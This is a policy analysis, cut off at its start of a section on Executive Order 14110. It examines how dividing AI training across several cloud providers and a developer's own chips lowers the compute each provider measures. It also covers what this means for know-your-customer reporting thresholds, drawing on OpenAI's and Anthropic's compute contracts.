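# Splitting AI training across cloud providers and owned hardware: effects on measured compute

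## How a provider counts compute and what splitting does to the count

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train an AI model. The largest models need so much of it that many developers rent machines from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Researchers and governments treat training compute as a rough sign of how capable, and how dangerous, a new model may be, and several laws and proposals impose duties when it exceeds a threshold. Some of these duties fall on the provider, which must work out from its own records how much compute a customer has used. Those records cover only what the provider sells, so if a customer splits the training of one model between two providers and its own machines, each provider's count falls short of the total.

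### From chip-hours to operations

The basic unit is the operation, which Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, define as a single calculation on computer hardware, typically a multiplication or an addition of two numbers. Training consists of a very large number of them. Software feeds data through the model in batches, measures how far the model's predictions miss, and adjusts the parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. For a transformer, the usual design of a language model, Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, give the common estimate of six operations per parameter for one pass forward and back. Each token of training text (a word or a piece of one) requires such a pass, so that

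training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A model with one trillion parameters and about 17 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs some 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion.

Developers run this arithmetic on accelerators, chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Real workloads never reach the peak because a chip spends part of its time waiting for data from its memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a workload achieves.

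A provider knows the parameters and tokens only if the customer discloses them. What it does know is the bill. Providers charge for chips by the hour, as Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out, and chip-hours convert to operations:

operations = chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak speed × utilisation.

At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. To finish in 100 days, which Seferis and Fist give as the typical length of a large run, it needs a little over 29,000 chips working around the clock.

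Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate compute accounting and describe two ways to do it. A theoretical estimate combines the chips, their peak speed and the rental time from billing records with an assumed utilisation. An empirical estimate replaces the assumption with readings from the hardware, such as on-chip counts of executed instructions or the rate at which data moves in and out of the chip's memory. Power consumption can also help, but it does not rise in proportion to the work done, so the provider has to calibrate it for each device. In interviews with six commercial providers, Heim and colleagues found that companies often already collect such readings to improve their services. Providers do not normally look at a customer's code or data.

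Chip-hours are more reliable than utilisation, because the provider controls the machines and sends the invoice, so customers can hardly falsify the number. If a provider assumed 34% utilisation, the value in one of Heim and colleagues' illustrations, it would convert the 70 million chip-hours to 8.5 × 10^25 operations. At 50%, the total would be 1.25 × 10^26. Such conversions need checking. The same illustration equates 10^26 operations with around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days, without stating a peak speed. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 34% utilisation, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and about 38,000 of them would be enough for the run.

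Hardware readings let a provider count operations without guessing utilisation, but the count still includes operations that contribute nothing to the finished model. Developers test designs, repeat failed attempts and refine their methods before and around the final run. Egan and Heim estimate that a customer's total use could be two to four times the compute of the training itself, so a customer with a 10^26-operation run might use 2 to 4 × 10^26 operations in all. A regulator can tolerate this error because the customer's total is an upper bound on the compute of any single job, even when the provider cannot tell one job from another.

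The bound holds only for work done at that provider. If the customer does part of the run elsewhere, a low figure still shows that they trained nothing bigger on this provider's chips, but it doesn't establish how big the model is.

### Dividing one run

Suppose the customer divides the 10^26 run equally among five providers. Each provider bills about 14 million chip-hours, from which it calculates 2 × 10^25 operations. The customer's experiments might raise these figures, but even if total use were four times the run, each provider would count only 8 × 10^25 operations under an equal split. Anyone who wants the true total needs all five records and must know that they belong to the same customer and the same model.

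The customer can split the run in sequence across five providers. The first provider trains the model a fifth of the way, then the customer saves the weights (the current values of the parameters), copies them to the second provider and resumes training there, repeating this for a total of four handovers. With 29,000 chips at each provider, each fifth takes 20 days. Seferis and Fist consider this the most straightforward and economically feasible way to break up a run, because the technical work stays almost the same and only the logistics change.

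A parallel split is harder. All five providers run the training for the full 100 days, with about 5,900 chips each. In the simplest version, each site trains a complete copy of the model on its own portion of the data and combines its updates with those from the other sites. Sites can also hold different parts of one model. Copies ordinarily exchange updates after each training step, and each exchange is about as large as the model, so developers prefer a single cluster, a group of computers with very fast connections between them. Low-communication training, in which sites exchange updates rarely or in compressed form, reduces the need for such fast connections.

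Finally, the customer can move part of the work onto chips that it owns. If 40% of the run goes there, the five providers together account for only 6 × 10^25 operations. Even if they shared all their records, they would miss the other 4 × 10^25, which nobody bills for. The owned part can run before, after or alongside the rented parts.

| How the customer runs 10^26 operations | Operations at each provider | All providers together | Chips at each provider |
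|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 10^26 | 10^26 | 29,000 for 100 days |
| Five providers in sequence | 2 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 29,000 for 20 days |
| Five providers in parallel | 2 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 5,900 for 100 days |
| Five providers in parallel, 40% on owned chips | 1.2 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 3,500 for 100 days |

These numbers assume that splitting does not reduce efficiency and that the owned chips are also H100s. In practice, chips that wait for updates from a distant site have lower utilisation, so training the same model takes more chip-hours. A provider that still assumed 40% utilisation would somewhat overstate the compute done on its chips, but hardly by enough to make up for the four fifths missing from its count.

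Splitting the run across several regions of one provider has a much weaker effect. Heim and colleagues regard such runs as relatively easy to detect, because a single company holds all the records. The measured compute falls only if that company counts by account or data center and doesn't add up each customer's total. If the customer buys through subsidiaries, the provider must also trace them to their ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain.

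### Accumulated totals and capacity at one moment

The figures in operations are cumulative, so they grow with every hour of use and never go down. Capacity is the combined speed, in operations per second, of all the chips that a customer can use at a given moment. It returns to zero when the customer gives the chips back.

The capacity a customer needs to reach a given compute total depends on how long it trains. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer would accept at most about 18 months for training a leading model. A customer that stretched the 10^26 run to that length would need only about 5,300 H100s instead of 29,000, but its accumulated total would be the same. Training slowly can therefore keep a customer under a limit on capacity but not under a limit on the total, at least while the work stays with one provider.

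When a run is split in sequence, each of the five providers supplies the full 29,000 chips but only a fifth of the total compute. Measuring capacity at any one of them would reveal a customer operating at the scale of a 10^26 run. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate the rate of compute use as well as the total. Estimating the rate adds little when the run is split in parallel, because each provider then supplies only a fifth of both the capacity and the total.

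A regulator can add the compute totals from separate jobs to get a larger total, but Seferis and Fist note that rates do not aggregate this way. Adding the capacities of five providers used one after another would give about 146,000 chips, although no more than 29,000 ever ran at once. Rates do add up when jobs run simultaneously, so anyone summing capacity needs to know when each job ran.

US export controls express capacity in a unit of their own, total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department agency that administers these controls, refers for the definition to a technical note in the list of controlled goods. The formula is

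TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step is a multiplication followed by an addition, hence the factor of two. Manufacturers' data sheets usually count both already, so in practice one multiplies the advertised peak, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits. For the H100, a slightly more exact peak gives 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so the product is the same. Without the weighting by length, a manufacturer could double a chip's apparent power by quoting its speed on shorter numbers.

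The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs, according to the instructions for licence applicants on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the US regulations. The 29,000 chips of the undivided run have an aggregate TPP of a little over 460 million, and each provider in the five-way parallel split supplies a little over 92 million.

A related unit, the H100-equivalent, expresses capacity as the number of H100s with the same peak speed. Nvidia's older A100, at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, counts as roughly 0.32 of an H100. At equal utilisation, the 10^26 run would take more than 220 million chip-hours on A100s, so a provider that counted hours without regard to chip type would badly misjudge it. Dividing an aggregate TPP by 15,832 also gives H100-equivalents. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)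 repeats a similar conversion from the news site TechCrunch, about 750 H100 or H200 chips for 12 million TPP, which is within about one percent of the exact value.

Neither TPP nor the H100-equivalent accounts for memory speed. This is a weakness because the H200 counts the same as the H100, even though its faster memory can raise utilisation. The Bureau of Industry and Security set a separate limit for memory bandwidth in its January 2026 rule. Both units also measure peak performance, so a customer's aggregate TPP is the same whether its chips sit idle or train models day and night.

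Capacity also depends on which machines are counted together. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that its definition of a supercomputer meant thousands of processing cores in the same location with a high-speed connection, and excluded computers that communicate over the internet across long distances. Under that definition, a run split among distant sites has no combined capacity. The agency's later rule on remote access is broader and adds together data centers that operate as a unified whole, including through digital links, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Capacity can also change after it is measured. One company that commented on the earlier controls complained to the agency that an installation below the limit on the day of sale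 might grow past it unnoticed with parts from other suppliers.

### Purpose, and whose duty it is to count

A provider's count is the same whatever the customer's reason for splitting the run. Compute structuring, a term that writers on AI governance adapted from banking, means splitting or altering workloads to stay below a threshold. Seferis and Fist also include attempts to make training resemble another kind of computing. A company that uses five providers because none of them has 29,000 free chips is not structuring, but each provider may hold the same records for it as for a company that chose five providers to avoid a report. A rule that applied only to structuring would therefore require someone to establish intent from other evidence, such as contracts, internal messages or a division that makes no commercial sense. A rule that added up all of a customer's compute would not require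 proof of intent, but it would also cover ordinary buyers.

A provider's duty covers only the computing it sells, so the provider can fully meet it while reporting 2 × 10^25 operations for a model that took five times as many. If the law places the duty on the developer, splitting the run does not remove it, because a developer's duty covers the whole model. The developer can calculate the total from the parameters and tokens, or by adding up its invoices and the logs of its own machines, and should arrive at 10^26 under every arrangement in the table.

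When a developer splits training across providers, the regulator loses a way to check the developer's reports. Heim and colleagues propose that providers keep records to complement rules for developers, partly because companies' reports about themselves may be unreliable. After a five-way split, a regulator with one provider's records can confirm a fifth of the compute the developer declares. The part on owned hardware is harder to check, since the company that would keep the records is the company under scrutiny. Egan and Heim describe extending the provider's duty to in-house computing as a possibility that needs more research. Heim and colleagues include in-house computing because they think a developer should not escape oversight by classifying its use as internal. They also ask for additional outside scrutiny where developer and provider are the same firm or close partners, because both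 then gain from a false report.

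## AI developers that already spread their computing

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both buy computing from many suppliers. Each owns at most a small share of the chips it uses, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Technology groups with large data centers of their own also rent computing. Epoch AI notes that Meta has signed cloud contracts. *SpaceX*, an article by Heffernan on a market-news site, repeats a report that Google agreed to rent about 110,000 chips from SpaceX for almost three years.

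### OpenAI

OpenAI used to depend on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and Microsoft remains a major supplier. According to Sacra's analyst profile *OpenAI diversifies cloud compute partners*, OpenAI has committed to spend $250 billion on Azure, and a renegotiation in October 2025 ended Microsoft's control over where OpenAI could place new work.

The largest dedicated sites are part of Stargate, OpenAI's programme for building data centers with partners. OpenAI announced that an agreement with Oracle would bring Stargate's capacity under development to more than 5 gigawatts, enough for over two million chips. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, Oracle installed Nvidia's GB200 systems and runs them as part of its cloud, and OpenAI reported that it had begun early training there. A developer does not have to own a dedicated site. In New Mexico, OpenAI will use chips that Oracle owns, according to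 Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, which projects about 5.1 million H100-equivalents there by the end of 2028. OpenAI has also leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, as Deutscher reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026).

Several other suppliers provide OpenAI with capacity on a smaller scale. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Taps AWS in $38 Billion Cloud Partnership Deal* describes a seven-year contract for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips at Amazon Web Services. The AI cloud company CoreWeave has a contract worth $22.4 billion, according to Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*. Tom's Hardware reports that the chipmaker Cerebras is to supply 750 megawatts of computing capacity for $10 billion. OpenAI added Google Cloud in the summer of 2025.

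Adding up these announcements would overstate OpenAI's capacity, because a chip supplier and a data center operator can both announce the same machines. Tom's Hardware also lists agreements for 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI designs and Broadcom helps produce. TensorWave, a cloud company, will rent 457 megawatts of AMD chips to OpenAI in several data centers from 2027. *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*, a Russian trade report from ServerNews, treats this contract as a continuation of the AMD partnership, so the 457 megawatts are probably part of the 6 gigawatts.

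OpenAI's reasons for this variety are commercial. OpenAI writes that partnerships let it build faster, reduce the risk of failed projects and keep its options open as technology changes. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a drastic shortage of computing for ChatGPT and a search for cheaper alternatives. According to DIGITIMES, OpenAI had also planned its own data centers but shelved them when lenders balked. Quartz's *Tracking OpenAI's flurry of deals with Nvidia, Walmart, AMD, and more* also cites bargaining power, since a customer with a second cloud can negotiate harder when renewing a contract.

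### Anthropic

Anthropic described its contracts in the prospectus (Form S-1) it published in October 2026 for its stock-market listing. The table draws on the summary in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. TPUs are AI chips designed by Google, and Trainium is Amazon's equivalent. The last column spreads each amount evenly over the contract's term, except for SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI business), where it uses the monthly price at full delivery.

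| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs, leased as equipment | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | $32 billion |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | $37 billion |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16 billion |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11 billion |
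| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | $7 billion |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Start not given |
| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Start not given |
| AMD | AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First delivery in 2027 | No fixed commitment |
| Google and other TPU suppliers | TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery 2028 to 2031 | Not fixed |

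An amended filing soon raised Google's minimum to $121.3 billion, as Sean reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

The prospectus gives dollar amounts but not power capacity in gigawatts. The fullest list of sites is in *What We Know About Anthropic's Infrastructure Commitments So Far*, a June 2026 survey by the trade newsletter Converge Digest. Amazon's contract allows for up to 5 gigawatts, and its main campus for Anthropic, in New Carlisle, Indiana, opened with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. Google was to provide more than 1 gigawatt during 2026, and Microsoft up to 1 gigawatt. SpaceXAI leased Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis cluster with over 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts of power. CoreWeave supplies more Nvidia chips on undisclosed terms, and Fluidstack, a British cloud company, is building sites in Texas and New York to Anthropic's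 requirements.

Anthropic's own announcements are consistent with this but contain fewer numbers. Anthropic called Amazon its "primary training partner" and described their joint cluster, Project Rainier, as spread across several US data centers. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced multiple gigawatts of new TPU capacity starting in 2027.

Anthropic is also moving toward sites of its own. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which partners obtain the land and power and manage the data centers while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. This figure may overlap with the Broadcom leases in the table.

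Anthropic bought most of this computing in a hurry. Its minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, according to Tom's Hardware. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributes the rush to demand for Claude that the company had not expected. Anthropic told investors that using several kinds of chip lowers its costs and its dependence on any one supplier. Analysts quoted in Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google* say it also gives Anthropic leverage in negotiations with Nvidia and protects it against interruptions in Nvidia's supply. These explanations come from the company and outside observers, but they fit the timing of the purchases.

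### What each supplier sees

Each supplier knows which chips it has delivered, and a cloud provider also knows when they ran. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it, may gain insight into its compute requirements. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* quotes the prospectus as saying they also have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". None of them can see beyond its own machines. Anthropic manages its capacity as a single pool and uses its own software to decide which work goes to which chips and which cloud, so only Anthropic has the complete record of where a model was trained.

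Invoices do not always show how much computing a customer used. Anthropic owes minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, so these providers need records of the hours that chips actually ran. Converting those hours into operations can still produce a large error if the provider assumes the wrong utilisation. Converge Digest repeats a report that Colossus 1 achieved only about 11% utilisation when SpaceXAI used it for its own models. A provider that assumed 40% for such work would overstate the number of operations by a factor of more than three.

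The total also mixes training with other work. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use accounted for at least 66%. These shares are for the whole company, and the split might differ between suppliers. For example, Anthropic might use one supplier's chips only to serve customers and another's only for training.

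Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI developers' models through their own clouds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether the chips used for this should count toward the developer's total. Anthropic pays for that capacity, but OpenAI did not before 2026, so a provider that assigned chips to whoever paid for them would have counted these chips for Anthropic but not for OpenAI.

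When computing equipment is leased, its owner may not hold all the records of its use. A company that leases out equipment at a fixed rent doesn't need to meter chip-hours, and the contractor that manages the building may see only power and maintenance data. Resale can also hide the customer from the owner. If Google offered the chips it rents from SpaceX to its own cloud customers, SpaceX would know that Google was the tenant but not necessarily which company was training a model on the chips.

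Since October 2026, any supplier has been able to look up Anthropic's largest contracts in public documents and see that Anthropic has many other suppliers. But outsiders who have read the prospectus still arrive at different totals. Forlini counts $542 billion to $567 billion and Tom's Hardware counts $782 billion to $807 billion, apparently because they treat leases, upper limits and estimates differently. Converting either total into operations requires knowing the chips, the prices and the hours.

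### Chinese companies that train abroad

When a developer trains AI in more than one country, the records of its computing are divided between countries as well as companies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their newest language models in rented data centers in Southeast Asia, where they could use Nvidia chips. In China they use other chips, including Chinese ones. A data center operator in Malaysia or Singapore would see the computing that such a company rented, but the computing done in China would appear only in records held there.

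Only the location of the training and the type of chips were reported. The motive is inferred, but the inference is strong, because US export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China and Chinese companies can rent them abroad without importing them. The US government responded to this way around the hardware restriction with its remote-access rule of November 2026. The practice is not compute structuring as defined above, because its apparent purpose was to obtain better chips, and nothing in the report suggests that the companies divided their work to keep a measured total below a threshold.

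### Small totals and multiple providers as evidence

Splitting does little to hide the size of a customer with one of the biggest contracts. If all 220,000 chips in Colossus 1 were H100s at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 2.3 × 10^26 operations in a month, more than twice the earlier example of a 10^26 run. Even at 11% utilisation, they would pass 10^26 operations in under two months. SpaceXAI therefore hardly needs other providers' records to know that its customer is a very large developer.

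A smaller supplier, by contrast, could rent computing to a leading developer and still count fewer than 10^26 operations. Uko reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that both companies were looking for sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts in September 2026, because they needed capacity before their giant campuses were ready. At Colossus 1's ratio of chips to power, such a site would hold roughly 15,000 to 22,000 chips. If these were H100s at 40% utilisation, the provider would count about 5 to 7 × 10^25 operations over a three-month rental, even though its customer would be one of the two largest independent developers in the world. Such short rentals are plausible, since Anthropic told investors that it buys short-term computing at a higher price when demand exceeds its long-term capacity.

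A low total at one provider is therefore weak evidence that the customer is small, even if that provider is one of its main suppliers. Microsoft's contract makes up about 7% of the combined annual cost of the five contracts with averages in the table, so anyone who took it for Anthropic's whole budget would underestimate it by a factor of about 15.

Using several providers is equally weak evidence of structuring, because nearly all large developers do it. Epoch AI names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI as the five developers at the frontier of computing in late 2025. All except SpaceXAI belong to companies that are known to rent from outside suppliers. How far such a sign should raise suspicion depends on how much more common it is among companies that structure than among those that don't:

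odds after seeing several providers = odds before × (share of structurers with several providers ÷ share of others with several providers).

Suppose, for illustration, that 2 of 100 large developers structure their computing and that both use several providers, as do 90 of the other 98. Then 2 of the 92 developers with several providers are structuring, or 2.2%, barely above the 2% rate among all 100. If only 10 of the other 98 used several providers, the share would be 2 in 12, or 17%. Using several providers may therefore be stronger evidence of structuring among smaller customers, for whom, as one analyst in Mint's report points out, running on many kinds of hardware is often not worth the effort.

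The contracts show that developers buy from several providers, but not that they divide a single training run among them. A company might train a model entirely on Amazon's chips and use Google's to serve customers, and then Amazon's count would cover the whole run. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its capacity between training, research and serving. Another analyst in Mint's report says moving between chip platforms is harder for training than for running a finished model. Splitting one run across different chips may therefore be much rarer than buying from several suppliers, and a provider with proof of such a split would have better grounds for asking the customer why.

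None of the contracts and reports described here shows a developer deliberately structuring its computing to avoid a reporting threshold. However, they are company statements and business news, which were not written to investigate such cases. The 2% in the example is an assumption, and the real rate is unknown.

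## The 2023 and 2024 proposals for reporting by cloud providers

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that sellers of AI computing should check their largest customers and report the risky ones. They expected this duty to fall on a small number of US companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle. Splitting a large training run among so few sellers looked difficult. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had contracts with about twice as many sellers, so the proposals of that period may no longer work.

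### Customer checks above a threshold

Banks must establish who their customers are, a duty known as know-your-customer (KYC). Egan and Heim would extend this duty to AI computing, but only for customers whose total computing operations reach a threshold. They suggest starting at the compute of the leading models of the time, GPT-4 and Claude 2, and letting the government revise the threshold as training methods and risks change. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, a comment published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), they make the practical case that providers have billing records and can restrict or shut off access at any time.

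Under the scheme, the provider keeps a running total of each customer's operations, and warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold give it time to prepare. By the time the customer reaches the threshold, the provider must have verified the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control it or own at least 25% of it. It must also have a general description of what the computing is for and, where relevant, details of anyone the customer sublets it to. If the checks are incomplete, the provider ends the customer's access. It reports customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government, for example because they appear on the US Entity List of restricted foreign organisations or request far more compute than leading models normally need.

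Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and a customer splits a run of that size equally between two providers. Each provider counts 5 × 10^25 operations and receives the 50% warning. With five providers, each counts 20% of the threshold and receives no warning. Experiments make detection more likely because they add to the customer's total use. If they double or quadruple that total, each of the five providers counts 40% or 80% of the threshold, respectively.

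Egan and Heim expect warnings to be rare. They predict that most customers will either use far less compute than the threshold or exceed it from the start, because leading models need orders of magnitude more compute than ordinary work. This is plausible for a customer's total use but not for its use at each provider. A very large customer that splits its training can fall between these extremes at every provider. The short rentals at small sites that OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking in September 2026 can have the same effect.

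Egan and Heim want each cloud provider to be responsible for recognising when several of its accounts belong to one company, and want providers to share information to help find customers who buy from more than one of them. They suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method by which two parties learn which entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. The method finds only matching entries, so a customer that used a different shell company with each provider would escape detection unless the providers also compared beneficial owners.

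Finding the same customer name at several providers would not prove much in today's market, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft would all list Anthropic as a customer. The providers would also have to compare amounts and dates, and researchers have since proposed an algorithm for combining such records. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that a provider might recognise a parallel split from the volume and destinations of a customer's data traffic, but describes this as challenging unless providers share information.

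Competition law is an obstacle because the companies that would exchange customer data are rivals. Egan and Heim cite as a precedent a statement by the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that a well-designed exchange of information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They ask both agencies for similar guidance on computing and mention legislation as another option.

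US constitutional law may also be an obstacle. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, says courts might treat providers as government agents if they had no purpose of their own for monitoring customer data. It also suggests that usage metrics may receive less protection than encrypted content. Chip-hours look fairly safe on both counts because they are usage metrics that providers need for billing, but providers would find it harder to identify a business purpose for comparing their chip-hours with a competitor's.

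### The argument that evasion takes more than ten providers

Heim and colleagues also favour sharing information, but they argue that a well-chosen threshold makes splitting impractical. They reason that a new generation of models generally needs about ten times the compute of the last one to be meaningfully better. If the government sets the threshold slightly above the compute used for the largest existing models, a next-generation run will use roughly ten times that much compute. To stay below the threshold everywhere, the customer must divide the run among more than ten providers. The customer must also find that many providers with enough chips, make the divided training work and avoid notice at every one. If training compute continues to grow exponentially while the threshold stays the same, the number of providers needed will grow in proportion to the compute.

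The arithmetic is simple:

number of providers > rented operations ÷ threshold.

For the 10^26 run used as an example so far, a threshold of 10^25 works as intended. Splitting the run evenly across five providers leaves 2 × 10^25 operations at each, so all five would have to act. The customer would need at least eleven providers to keep each share below the threshold. The table applies the formula to larger runs and a threshold of 10^26, the number in the 2023 US executive order.

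| Run | Share on owned chips | Rented operations | Fewest providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | None | 2 × 10^26 | 3 |
| 10^27 | None | 10^27 | 11 |
| 10^27 | 40% | 6 × 10^26 | 7 |
| 10^27 | 80% | 2 × 10^26 | 3 |
| 10^27, with as much again for experiments | None | 2 × 10^27 | 21 |

The main weakness is in the first row. A developer needs ten providers only if it makes the full jump to the next generation. Training a model with twice the threshold takes three providers, and that model would still be larger than any that existed when the government set the threshold.

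Owned hardware weakens the argument further, although a developer would need about 117,000 H100s to do 40% of a 10^27 FLOP run in 100 days. Few companies own that many, and regulators already know of those that do. Heim and colleagues suggest a registry of chip sales to check what computing providers declare, which might also reveal how many chips a developer owns. For in-house computing, they also suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections.

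To avoid a check, a customer needs the fewest providers when it splits the run equally, and it needs more if any provider cannot supply its full share. If five companies can each take 9.9 × 10^25 operations of the 10^27 run but all the others can each take only 5 × 10^25, the customer also needs eleven of the smaller ones, for a total of sixteen. Giving one provider too much triggers a check there. That provider still undercounts the run, but an investigator then has the customer's name and can ask the other providers about it.

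The claim about growth depends on whether the threshold stays fixed. Egan and Heim expected training compute to keep doubling every six to twelve months. At those rates, the largest runs would have grown 8 to 64 times larger in the three years after October 2023. At that size, a customer training at the frontier under a fixed threshold of 10^26 would now need 9 to 65 providers. But Egan and Heim also want a threshold that the government can adjust. If it rises with the largest models, the required number stays near ten.

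A fixed threshold also becomes easier to stay under over time in one respect. A developer can split training so that each provider supplies just under 10^26 operations, and faster chips and larger data centers allow more companies to supply that amount. Better training methods can also lower the compute that a dangerous model needs. If a model that once took 10^27 operations takes 3 × 10^26, four providers are enough to train it with each staying below the threshold.

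Publishing the threshold also lets evaders work out exactly how small each share must be. Tech Policy Press' *Cloud Wars* argues that such a specific threshold in the executive order makes it easier for malicious actors to adjust their behaviour. However, the ten-provider argument does not depend on secrecy, because the adjustment is meant to be expensive even for a customer who knows the threshold.

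### Capable providers in 2026

Heim and colleagues argue that few providers could take part in such a split because the cloud market is concentrated. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) describes a $600 billion industry still dominated by Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. But that description covers cloud computing in general, and a company with a small share of that market can still own enough AI chips for a tenth of a training run.

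The number of chips each provider needs depends on how the run is split. If eleven providers train in parallel for 100 days, a 10^27 run requires about 26,600 H100s from each. At the ratio of chips to power in SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 cluster, each provider's chips would draw about 36 megawatts. If the providers train in sequence, each must supply more than 290,000 H100s for nine days, which is more chips than Colossus 1 has. Very few companies could supply that many.

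The contracts of OpenAI and Anthropic give a rough count of sellers for the parallel case. Eight of these sellers almost certainly operate or are building enough capacity: Amazon, CoreWeave, Google, Lambda, Microsoft, Nscale, Oracle and SpaceXAI. For Lambda and Nscale, the only evidence is the size of their contracts. Each contract is worth over $40 billion, while an eleventh of the run costs less than $200 million at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Cerebras, Fluidstack and TensorWave would bring the total to eleven, though TensorWave's chips for OpenAI arrive only from 2027 and Fluidstack was still building its sites for Anthropic.

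The customer needs exactly eleven providers, which matches the count. That count is a minimum because it covers the suppliers of only two developers. It leaves out Alibaba and Tencent, which Heim and colleagues listed among the largest operators of data centers in 2024. A customer willing to train for 18 months would have even more providers to choose from, because each of eleven running in parallel would need only about 4,900 H100s.

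Companies that own enough chips may not have them free. OpenAI and Anthropic's search for small sites shows how tight the market was, and a 10^27 run would need roughly 15 to 20 such sites for three months. The eleven companies also sell different chips, made by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Cerebras, and training is hard to move between them. Egan and Heim observe that orders for thousands of chips usually go through sales teams, so employees at eleven companies would know of an unusually large order.

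The scarcity claim was therefore stronger in 2024 than it is now. There are probably enough capable sellers to split a training run eleven ways, but a customer would struggle to rent from eleven at once without attracting attention. Splitting it three or four ways looks like ordinary purchasing.

### RAND's model of hiding a run in small pieces

The research organisation RAND used game theory to study how large training runs could be detected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises an example from the study. BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, took 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train. In RAND's model, a customer could in theory present this run as 58 instances of 10^22 operations each, so a provider that looked only for single jobs above that size would not detect it.

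The calculation is the same as in the ten-provider argument, but a threshold in operations leaves a much larger gap if an "instance" means a single job than if it means all of a customer's jobs. Submitting 58 jobs to one provider is routine, whereas finding 58 providers would be a serious obstacle. If the provider added up each customer's total, as Egan and Heim propose, the 58 jobs would be counted as one run.

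RAND's example also shows why governments can't solve the problem by lowering the threshold. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs 10^22 operations in about 7,000 hours, so 100 chips do it in about three days. A provider that had to investigate every customer of that size would spend most of its effort on customers who will never train a leading model. A threshold is useful because it is selective, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes it as a regulatory trigger for deciding which models deserve closer attention.

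Other information can close some of the gap. According to Ansari, RAND identified the share of a chip's instructions that are multiply-accumulate steps as a sign of AI work. RAND also noted that KYC depends on data about a user's identity and intent rather than on a compute threshold. In tests that Ansari describes, workload classification, which uses measurements to judge whether a job is AI training, reached 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work, and accuracy falls when training is spread across providers. Even with a perfect classifier, a provider could only identify its own fifth of a run as training and would not see the other four fifths.

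### Executive Order 14110

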